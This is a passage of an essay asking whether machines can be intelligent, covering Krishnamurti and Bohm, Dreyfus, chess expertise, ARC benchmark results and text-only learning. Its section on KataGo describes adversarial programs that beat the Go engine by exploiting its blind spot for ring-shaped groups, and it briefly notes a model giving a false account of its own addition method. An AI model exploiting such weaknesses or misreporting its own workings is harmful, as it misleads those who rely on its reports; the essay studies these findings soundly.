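
Put together, the two men's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Thought is the response of memory.
2. Whatever works only from memory is mechanical.
3. A machine can take over whatever is mechanical.
4. Intelligence is perception that memory does not produce.
5. So a machine that does everything thought does is not thereby intelligent.

The conclusion rules out intelligent machines only if one adds the premise that a machine can never have anything beyond memory and what memory produces. Krishnamurti added this premise when he asked Chandmal whether perception was intelligence and continued, "If it is, the machines can't do it."

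The argument also groups ordinary thinking people with computers and separates both from insight, whereas most writers who doubt that machines are intelligent separate people from computers. A Krishnamurti Foundation podcast, *Krishnamurti on Artificial Intelligence and Computers*, quotes Krishnamurti contrasting supreme intelligence with both the artificial intelligence of a computer and "the artificial intelligence of thought".

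Krishnamurti therefore accepts something close to the identity claim, because he thinks a machine that can do what thought does is doing the same kind of thing. But he compares the two only in broad terms, saying that both store experience, respond from it and correct themselves. At that level almost any system that learns resembles a person. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers compared much smaller steps, and we can't predict from Krishnamurti's comparison what such a study will find.

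His view also seems to favour the ceiling claim. In a 1980 talk he said that both minds and computers move "from the known to the known", and a language model starts from an enormous record of what people already know. Yet the same limit would apply to people, except when they have an insight. He also told Bohm that the conclusion of an insight is thought, even though the insight isn't, so the record contains the results of past insights. A model trained on physics books can draw on Newton's conclusions. Neither man explains how far a person or a machine could get by rearranging conclusions of that quality.

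### Whether memory could produce insight

Bohm and Krishnamurti's argument depends on the claim that intelligence is not a product of thought. In their 1972 dialogue, Bohm says they can take this for granted. When Krishnamurti asks why, Bohm answers that thought is mechanical and intelligence is not, which assumes the point in dispute. His book makes the claim true by definition, because it defines "thought" to include every conditioned response of memory and "intelligence" as responses free of conditioning. People do have flashes of understanding, but these definitions don't show that any of them came from outside memory.

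With Chandmal, Krishnamurti makes a different argument. Thought produced war, so if it also produced intelligence, the intelligence would be "on the same level" as war and wouldn't deserve the name. This is a bad argument because the same source can produce both good and bad things, and Krishnamurti himself says that thought gave the world sanitation.

Bohm's best reason is that a shuffle of memories has no tendency to suit the situation. That is true of a kaleidoscope, but a mechanical process can also discard what doesn't fit, as a chess program does when it rejects losing moves. Bohm could fairly reply that a programmer first had to see what counts as losing. But that reply doesn't work for natural selection, which sorts variations by how well they suit their surroundings without anybody perceiving the fit. So a process can arrive at things that fit without an unconditioned perceiver to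 guide it, and it would take a further reason to think that minds can't work this way.

The word "mechanical" also covers too many different properties. When Bohm asks what it means, Krishnamurti answers "repetitive, measurable, comparative", and Bohm adds "dependent". But a process can be dependent without being repetitive. A program that prints the digits of π depends entirely on its instructions, yet the digits never settle into a repeating pattern. Showing that thought depends on memory therefore doesn't show that it can only repeat itself.

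*Wholeness and the Implicate Order* also argues that nobody can consistently deny unconditioned perception. If someone says that heredity and upbringing determine everything people do, Bohm asks whether that statement is itself only a product of heredity and upbringing. Bohm thinks that a speaker who says yes denies that their own words could mean anything, and that making any statement therefore implies that people can perceive truth freely. But a statement can have causes and still be true. A pocket calculator's circuits determine what it displays, and the display is right because the circuits follow the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, a strict upbringing might cause someone to check the evidence before believing things.

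### The brain and the radio

Both men accept that intelligence needs a healthy brain. Krishnamurti says it can't function if the brain is hurt, and Bohm says it can't exist without the brain. Neither concludes that the brain produces it. Krishnamurti calls the brain only an instrument, and Bohm compares the relation to his need for food. He can't exist without eating, but what he eats doesn't determine everything he thinks. They also agree that intelligence operates when the brain is quiet. Bohm compares this quiet to a zero reading on a Wheatstone bridge, an electrical instrument on which zero shows that the two sides balance.

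In his book, Bohm likens the brain to a radio receiver. A radio makes meaningless noise when its output feeds back into its input, but when it responds to a broadcast, it brings in an order that began somewhere else. For Bohm, the ultimate source is an unknown "universal flux" that underlies both mind and matter and that no branch of science could describe. The effects of brain injury don't refute him by themselves, because a broken radio also stops playing music it never composed. It would be stronger evidence against him if injuries to different parts of the brain changed *which* things a person could see as relevant, since a fault in a radio can distort the sound of a play but can't change its plot.

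The radio comparison is a problem for Krishnamurti's view of machines, because a radio is a machine. If a brain made of ordinary matter can respond to something beyond its own mechanical activity, he would need to explain why a computer never could. Calling computers mechanical doesn't explain it, since both men say the brain is mechanical too when thought runs on its own.

Krishnamurti also says that thought is measurable and intelligence is not. If so, no performance could show whether anything has intelligence. Astra's score on FrontierMath and its failure to notice what matters in a picture wouldn't be evidence either way. People's behaviour couldn't show that anyone has ever had an insight in this sense either.

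Bohm doesn't quite keep to this rule. He tells Krishnamurti that the harmony in mathematics results from intelligence, even though a mathematician's train of thought is usually untidy. If a finished piece of mathematics can be a sign of intelligence, a machine's mathematics could be one too, unless its harmony came from the people whose work the machine learned from. Researchers could investigate where the harmony came from.

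### A description of the mind as people find it

A defender can answer that Krishnamurti was describing the present condition of the mind, which people can check by watching their own, and that these objections mistake his description for a theory of what minds are or must be. The Pari Center's *Bohmian Psychology* calls his philosophy "neither mystical nor Indian" and presents it as a factual account of everyday psychology.

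In 1963 Krishnamurti told an audience in Benares that people were *becoming* poor imitations of computers, which implies that they needn't be. He gave examples anyone can recognise. A man says "I am an Indian" because he was born in India, dislikes one person because of an old hurt, and likes another who flattered him. In the seminar, Krishnamurti asked everyone to forget the computer for a moment and examine the brain in themselves. He then asked whether there is a perception that isn't a material process, and added that "there may not be."

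This is persuasive as a description of how much of life is habit, and it doesn't need Bohm's universal flux. But self-observation is a poor guide to where a sudden understanding comes from. People don't experience the steps by which they remember a name, and an idea that memory had put together could seem sudden for the same reason.

Krishnamurti tells of walking in the mountains of California, hearing a rattlesnake and jumping before he had time to think. He credits the unconscious, which he says is much quicker than the conscious mind. The jump was correct, but it is hard to explain without some stored response to snakes, learned or inherited. He also asks Chandmal to see that thought can't produce intelligence as clearly as Chandmal knows that a cobra is poisonous, but people mostly learn that about cobras from other people.

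Krishnamurti also told Chandmal that thought could not produce intelligence "under any circumstances". This goes well beyond description, because nobody can find it out by looking at their own mind as it is now. Chandmal objected that he had followed the whole argument and was no more intelligent for it. Krishnamurti answered that Chandmal hadn't really seen it. If every listener who remains unchanged has by definition failed to see it, no listener's experience can count against the claim.

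So the defence works for Krishnamurti's criticism of ordinary thinking but not for his claim about machines. The observation "my mind mostly runs on habit" doesn't imply that a computer can never do anything else.

### A badly posed question

Bohm says in the 1972 dialogue that people tend to keep worrying at a question until they see deeply that it has no meaning. Suppose that a mathematician is trying to find the sum of this unending series:

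1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

If she pairs the terms from the beginning, she gets (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which is 0. If she leaves the first term alone and pairs the rest, she gets 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, which is 1. If she calls the sum S, everything after the first term is −S, so S = 1 − S, and S is ½. She spends a week looking for the mistake in two of the three calculations.

Then she realises that she has been asking the wrong question, because nobody has told her what it means to add up a list that never ends. The running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, … The usual definition of the sum is the number that the running totals approach, but these don't approach any number, so the series has no sum. Another definition uses the number that the *average* of the running totals approaches, which is ½. The answers 0 and 1 each came from looking at every second total. She no longer has to choose between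 the three calculations, because she can see how each one produced its answer.

Bohm could describe this as insight. For a week, she drew one piece of algebra after another from memory, and she could not tell from any of it that she should stop. Her search ended when she perceived that the whole approach was irrelevant and, with that, saw a new order in which all the parts fitted. She used thought afterwards to write it down.

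Learned recognition could also explain the same week. She has met meaningless expressions before, such as 1 divided by 0, and her teachers trained her to ask for definitions. She has also learned that when several careful calculations disagree, the mistake is often in an assumption they share. Eventually this problem resembled those earlier ones strongly enough for her to notice. It felt sudden because she was aware of the result but not of the comparison.

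The second description, learned recognition, predicts that mathematicians who have dealt with many badly posed questions should spot a new one sooner than beginners do, and that a reminder of a similar case should help. If experience made no difference, that would count against it. Bohm's description is compatible with either result, since he can say that insight is unpredictable. Learned recognition has more difficulty explaining how someone first noticed that unending sums need a definition, because that person had no earlier cases of the same kind to recognise. They may have drawn on less similar cases, but anyone who says so should be able to name them.

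When a language model answers "it depends what you mean by the sum", we learn very little about the model, because textbooks discuss this series and it was probably trained on them. We would learn more if a model correctly gave this answer to a question that every specialist had thought was sound. If learned recognition explains what the mathematician did, the model would have done much the same. Krishnamurti would have to call the model's remark thought and could call hers insight, even if the two remarks were identical.

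## Intelligence as recognising what matters

Some cognitive scientists think that understanding a situation largely means picking out the few things in it that matter and grouping them usefully, and that this is the hard part of thinking. In their view, memory and practice can help, and a machine might be able to do it too. This idea of perception is more modest than one in which an insight might be missing from one of two identical remarks. It also makes predictions, whereas nobody can test for that kind of missing insight.

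### Descriptions made by hand

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, call this ability *high-level perception*. It turns a mass of raw information into an understanding of what is going on. Someone who walks into a kitchen takes in light and sound and concludes that the people there have been quarrelling. Chalmers and his co-authors complained that much of traditional AI left this step out. Programmers described a situation by hand in a tidy notation, and the program reasoned from their description.

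One of their examples is BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others that rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Its makers supplied each planet's average distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P. BACON then followed simple rules. If two columns of numbers rise together, divide one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, multiply them. Stop when a column stays constant. With distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years, three planets are enough to show how it works:

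| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these too. The product, D³/P², is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

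A patient schoolchild could find Kepler's law in a table with two columns, once somebody had decided that those two numbers matter out of everything one could record about a planet, such as its colour, its brightness and its position against the stars. Kepler had no such table and no assurance that there was a law to find.

Chalmers and colleagues argued that such programs can't be repaired, even in principle, by adding a separate module that perceives the situation and passes a description to the part that reasons, because perception isn't separable from the rest of thinking. A letter puzzle of the kind Hofstadter's group studied illustrates their reasoning. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to? Someone who sees six letters changes the last one and gets *iijjkl*. Someone who sees three pairs gets *iijjll*, which most people find better. The pairs stand out because *abc*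 has three parts, so a module that described *iijjkk* before the comparison began would have no basis for choosing which description to pass on. The group's program Copycat therefore builds the description and the comparison together, and each can change the other.

"Even in principle" seems too strong. A module could pass on several descriptions or take requests for a new one, and many psychologists who study analogy still find it useful to treat it as a series of separate steps. In a review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) raises the possible criticism that Copycat's designer writes in advance the small procedures the program uses to notice things. Copycat improved on BACON, whose makers chose what it would look at, but people still did some of the perceiving by choosing the kinds of thing Copycat could notice.

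### Relevance and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the same kind of program from the 1960s onwards, in works including *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He held that expertise depends mainly on unconscious skill, which nobody can fully write out as rules. For example, an experienced driver sees a gap closing and slows down without calculating. Philosophers call this skilled coping.

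Dreyfus also raised the problem of relevance. Suppose a program stores a million facts and has to find the ten that bear on a given case. A rule for finding them has to account for the kind of case it is. But classifying the case requires picking out its relevant features, which requires another rule, and so on.

It is also impossible to list in advance what might turn out to be relevant. No sensible list of facts relevant to bridge would include whether a bystander looks bored, but the psychologist James McClelland, in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, tells a story in which this matters. He believes he heard it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, though he can't say whether it happened. Jeff, a good bridge player, is about to play a hand that looks easy. Al, who has walked round the table and seen everyone's cards, stays to watch. Jeff reasons that Al would have lost interest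 if the hand were easy, so he looks for a way it could go wrong, finds one unlikely danger, plans for it and wins.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, was unimpressed by Dreyfus's use of philosophers who describe experience from the inside. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he says that whether a mechanical arm can move fast enough to catch a ball is a routine technical problem to which such descriptions can't be relevant. Papert has a point, because the fact that drivers don't notice themselves following rules doesn't show what their brains are doing. The regress about relevance is harder to dismiss, but it is a problem only for a machine that selects its facts by explicit rules.

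Experiments on chess players give better evidence than introspection does. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud about a position. The best players didn't look many more moves ahead than the weaker ones, but they considered better moves from the start. He also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters got almost all of it right, while weaker players got much less right.

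William Chase and Herbert Simon published a version with an important control in 1973. A master, a good club player and a beginner each looked for five seconds at a board with about two dozen pieces on it. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master put back about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others. So the master didn't have a better memory for boards in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, so that a castled king behind its pawns is one thing to remember instead of several. Three players is a very small sample, and later studies found that masters keep a slight advantage even on random boards, but the main result has held up well.

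The chess studies support the idea that much of an expert's skill lies in seeing. They also show that this kind of seeing comes from experience, though Bohm and Krishnamurti would have denied that insight does. It is also narrow, since moving the pieces to random squares removed nearly all of the master's advantage.

### The dalmatian

McClelland illustrates recognition with a well-known photograph of a dalmatian sniffing the ground. The print is so stark that at first most people see only blotches of ink, and no single blotch looks like part of a dog. Once they see the dog, they recognise some blotches as spots on its coat and others as leaves. They even see the outline of its back in places where the print has no line. Recognising the parts and recognising the whole depend on each other, so a program that had to label every blotch before looking for a dog would never find one.

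In the 1980s McClelland and David Rumelhart built neural networks to imitate this process. In a simple version, each unit in the network stands for a guess about the picture and repeatedly adjusts its activity:

aᵢ = f(Σ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + eᵢ), summed over the other units j

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is how strongly unit j raises or lowers it, eᵢ is the evidence directly from the picture, and f keeps the result within limits. Suppose one unit stands for "there is a dog", another for "this blotch is a spot" and another for "this blotch is a leaf". Weak evidence for a dog raises "spot", which then raises "dog" further and lowers "leaf". After some rounds, the network settles on a reading in which the guesses are consistent with each other.

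The perceptual view is hard to use against machines in general. If thinking is largely recognition, a trained network comes much closer to thinking than BACON did. Nobody gives the network a list of what is relevant, because training adjusts its weights. Most of Dreyfus's arguments were about programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and they apply to networks only with extra premises.

McClelland thought that the networks of about 2021 took far fewer considerations into account than people do. One of his tests is a story in which John puts beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. John will find the beer gone if someone has taken it, and warm if someone has taken the ice. McClelland guessed that GPT-3 might already get this right.

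Recognising something is easier than recognising what matters, so a good test has to change the surface of a problem while keeping the underlying idea the same. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an early test of this kind by Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis, who gave GPT models letter puzzles like Hofstadter's, first in the normal alphabet and then in one with some letters out of place. People did well on both, but the models did worse on the second. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since used the same approach on much stronger systems.

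### A blind spot in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a trained network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. It plays far better than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program to find positions that KataGo misjudges. Their program won by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to protect in time. An amateur can see that such a group is in danger, but KataGo could still lose even when it searched as many as ten million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

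KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that the version of December 2023 still lost 65% of its games to a retrained attacker. The main developer added more positions, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even though that version searched much more deeply. The extra training helped, since the attackers won less often than they had against the original. But the new attacks used rings of other shapes, which people can easily deal with. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning that a ring is a group like any other and dies when the opponent surrounds it.

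The contest wasn't entirely fair, because the attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, whereas a human champion would presumably notice after losing the same way twice. No top human player has been tested like this, and people might turn out to have odd blind spots too. Still, the ring is an ordinary feature of the game, unlike the invisible changes to photographs that fool image classifiers. KataGo can beat every human player without reliably recognising something that ordinary players see at a glance, so its strength can't just be a better version of how they see the board.

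### Learning an unfamiliar game

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) summarises as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. By this definition, if two players start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is more intelligent. KataGo has played vastly more games than any person could, which counts against it on this measure. Legg and Hutter's formula measures success, so it has no separate term for how much practice went into making the agent.

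Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together, how to count, and what is inside what. They also require some perception, because the grid is given as separate cells and the solver has to see which ones make up an object. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that this can depend on the context.

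For years these puzzles were easy for people and very hard for machines. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the harder second edition, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Some of that gain may come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes that leading models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours for the numbers. On Chollet's definition, a score reached after a million practice puzzles shows less intelligence than the same score reached without them.

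The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few possible actions, and must find out what they do and what counts as winning. Apart from a small bonus for beating people, the score for each level is

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the system used. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, so trying things at random earns almost nothing. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level.

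When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes between moves, so the model loses the reasoning behind each move before it makes the next. The other harness preserves that reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. The difference was largest at the low setting for reasoning effort, where ARC Prize recorded 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an earlier example. No leading model on the official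 leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Some of the models' apparent failure to understand the games was therefore due to losing their earlier reasoning.

It isn't obvious which figure is fairer. The standard harness is the same for all models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier scores. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher figure seems more relevant for comparing models with people. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software that contains knowledge of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

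With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact shorthand for where things were, how they worked and what it planned to do next. BACON's makers supplied this kind of description for their program, but Astra came up with good descriptions itself, in games whose rules it had to discover.

However, the score counts only actions, not cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, whereas Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. Outsiders also do not know how much Astra had practised on similar games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to think this practice matters. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and scored below it when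 a game combined rules in a less familiar way. People also come to the test with experience, in many cases including years of video games.

The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 states that machine reasoning is tied to what a model knows and that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. The chess studies suggest that this overstates how independent human reasoning is from knowledge. A master looking at a random board can reason as well as ever but sees little more than a beginner does. People may depend less on familiar material than models do, but that is a difference of degree, and Astra's results suggest it is shrinking.

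### Right answers by other rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule a model used to produce it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve 480 simple puzzles and state the rule for each. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, an ARC-style collection in which each puzzle is based on one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models received the grids as numbers, with each number representing a colour. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule used the idea the puzzle's designers intended, used another pattern that fitted the examples, or didn't fit the examples.

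In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to return the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often. The rule fitted the examples and gave the correct answer. In another, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

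OpenAI's o3 answered about 76% of the puzzles correctly, and people answered 73% correctly. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude.

A model can describe its own method falsely, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added two numbers. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules at least describe what the models did to the grids. The comparison with people is less certain, because people saw coloured pictures and might have used numerical tricks too if they had seen only numbers. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify.

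The study also found the opposite error. When the models received pictures, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It had often recognised what mattered but failed to produce the right grid, so judging it by the score alone would have underestimated it.

These models date from 2025, and two later studies tested whether newer ones understand the rules they apply. *PotARCin* tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write the puzzle's rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. Part of this drop is expected, since a 90% chance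 of passing each of five independent tasks gives only a 59% chance of passing them all. The researchers also didn't give people the five tasks. Stronger evidence of poor understanding is that models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly, which would seem odd in a person who understood it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave models ten test grids for every puzzle instead of one or a few. The best freely downloadable model tested solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of grids overall, and if those successes had been spread randomly, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. So it seems to have mastered some rules and grasped many others only partially or unreliably.

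Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the model represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving something, tended to have similar representations. This tendency was weaker for puzzles that shared an idea such as "inside and outside". The model therefore groups puzzles by something more abstract than appearance, but not quite as the designers did. Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses its grouping to find its answers, and nobody has checked how people would group the same puzzles.

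A system that solves a puzzle by a different rule has still solved it. A few examples never determine a single rule, and "the second smallest of the rarest numbers" correctly describes the examples in Claude's puzzle. As long as two rules give the same answers, the systems that use them are equally capable. But if someone numbers the colours differently, the rule about the middle still works and Claude's may not. How much this matters depends on how often the rules give different answers in the cases people care about, and a test whose grids all resemble one another won't reveal that.

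The identity claim has less support. o3 matched people's accuracy but relied on different concepts much more often than they did, so human-level accuracy doesn't guarantee human concepts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, similarly reports that the tasks that are hard for people are not in general the ones that are hard for AI systems. None of this supports the ceiling claim, because an unfamiliar way of dividing up a problem may be better or worse than ours. Gemini's was worse in the puzzle about removing objects, while Astra's shorthand worked better than whatever most people used.

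What matters in a task can depend on its rules or on what its designers intended. KataGo's mistake is a mistake by the rules of Go, because the ring of stones is about to be captured. Gemini's focus on the colour numbers is a mistake only because the people who chose the numbers meant nothing by them. A person who sees a green square and a magenta one would never think to ask which colour is larger, but a model receives the colours as 3 and 6, and nothing in that input is a reason to ignore their order.

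## What text leaves out of the world it describes

A model that receives a green square as the digit 3 has no access to the colour, and most written description loses something in a similar way. A bread recipe doesn't contain the smell of the dough or how it feels after enough kneading. The cook who wrote it counted on readers with noses and hands. Many people think this limits what a language model can understand, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

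1. A model trained only on text can learn only what it can get from text.
2. Text records only part of what people perceive and do.
3. Human understanding depends on the part that text doesn't record.
4. So a model trained only on text can't understand as people do.

A text can imply things it doesn't state. A diary that never mentions rain may mention umbrellas, a cancelled picnic and a leaking roof. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that no learner could infer the missing information from the text.

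### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where *form* is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to get across, which concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window, and a listener understands the sentence by recovering that intention.

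In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, so it sends back a compliment that B often used in similar contexts. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

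Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do much better, but that doesn't refute them, because companies also train these chatbots on ratings and usually on pictures, and Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other kinds of data. But they also say that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This follows only if the octopus can do nothing but memorise, as was the case for Block's tape machine.

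Bender and Koller also give a narrower example, about the programming language Java. A model that learns from Java code alone, without seeing what any program does, cannot know how to run one. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a model could learn from these tests if its developers equipped it to interpret them, but they count this as partial grounding, meaning some connection between words and what they refer to.

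This concession seems to mean more than they allow. The web is full of posts in which someone pastes a program, its output, and a complaint about the output. Others report that a shelf was 80 centimetres long, the alcove was 78, and the shelf didn't fit. These posts are only text, but they record what happened when people tried things, and a model that has to predict how a post ends gets a lower loss if it can work out the result.

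Some things, such as which side is left, can't be learned from text alone. A learner could find out that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with their right hand. But if someone swapped the two words in every text ever written, the sentences would fit together just as well, so nothing in them shows which side is which. The science writer Martin Gardner wrote about the Ozma problem, which is how to explain left and right to aliens through signals alone, and named it after a project that listened for signals from other planets. Physicists have known since 1957 that the aliens could tell left from right by doing an experiment with radioactive cobalt themselves.

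The gap may be small, however. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that matched some direction words to positions on a grid. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could often apply other direction words correctly. It had apparently learned from text how the words relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

### Sensation, action and unwritten thinking

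In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue more broadly that language is only one way of recording knowledge and suits some kinds much better than others. Reading a score is different from hearing the music, and neither gives anyone the skill to play it. Pictures have limits too, since nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly". Browning and LeCun compare language models to students who have picked up the jargon of a subject, and conclude that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

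Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models could remember only about a paragraph, and could explain long division without being able to do it. Their main claim doesn't depend on those failures, but it combines the loss of sensation, action and unwritten thinking, which don't all have the same consequences.

Sensation is the most obvious thing text leaves out, but people blind from birth still know a great deal about colour. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults agreed with sighted ones less often about the colours of particular objects, but the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. They also made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects, such as whether two of the same kind would share a colour. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox as a baby, became a professor of mathematics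 at Cambridge in 1711. He lectured on optics and understood the theory of light better than nearly all sighted people.

Blind people have their other senses, and they learn words in conversation with people who can put an object in their hands. So their case shows that someone can do without one sense, but not that a learner can do without all of them. It also shows that someone can lack an experience of something and still think deeply about it.

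Acting lets a learner find out what causes what. Someone watching the street will notice that open umbrellas and rain go together, and can learn that umbrellas don't cause rain by opening one on a dry day. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review contrasts people, who actively seek information, with systems that passively predict the next token. Text reports a huge number of other people's experiments, but a model in pretraining can't choose an experiment to resolve its own uncertainty.

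Of the things text leaves out, unwritten thinking bears most directly on depth, but Browning and LeCun give it the least attention. They mention only that people and animals plan by imagining things without words. The mathematician who spent a week on 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … might publish half a page containing her final definition and none of the calculations that misled her. Training on that half page exposes a model to the new idea but to very little of how someone arrives at one. Notebooks, letters and online discussions preserve some of this thinking, but far more of it is never written down.

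### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever replies that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this goes beyond statistics, because the statistics of text result from people's thoughts and feelings and the world they live in. He has also given the example of predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel, just before the detective reveals it, which takes more than knowing which words usually follow "the murderer is".

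Browning and LeCun concede that because a puzzle has few right answers and countless wrong ones, a model has to acquire some real skill to keep predicting the right ones. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the models' coherence may come from constraints built into human language, which become apparent only at a very large scale.

Sutskever's argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if its probabilities match those of the process that produced the text, for every text that process could produce. Real models are imperfect, and researchers train them on a limited sample. Several different internal methods might predict that sample almost equally well, and only some of them would resemble the world. Researchers have to look inside a model or give it an unfamiliar task to find out which kind it has learned.

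### The hidden Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they turn those discs over, and every legal move turns over at least one. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as E6, and doesn't record the colour of any disc or which discs were turned over.

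In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games, without telling it the rules or even that the squares form a grid. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Another model, trained without any games that began on one of the four possible opening squares, had an error rate of just 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

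The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to classify each square of the board as empty, black or white from the model's internal activity. At best, the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

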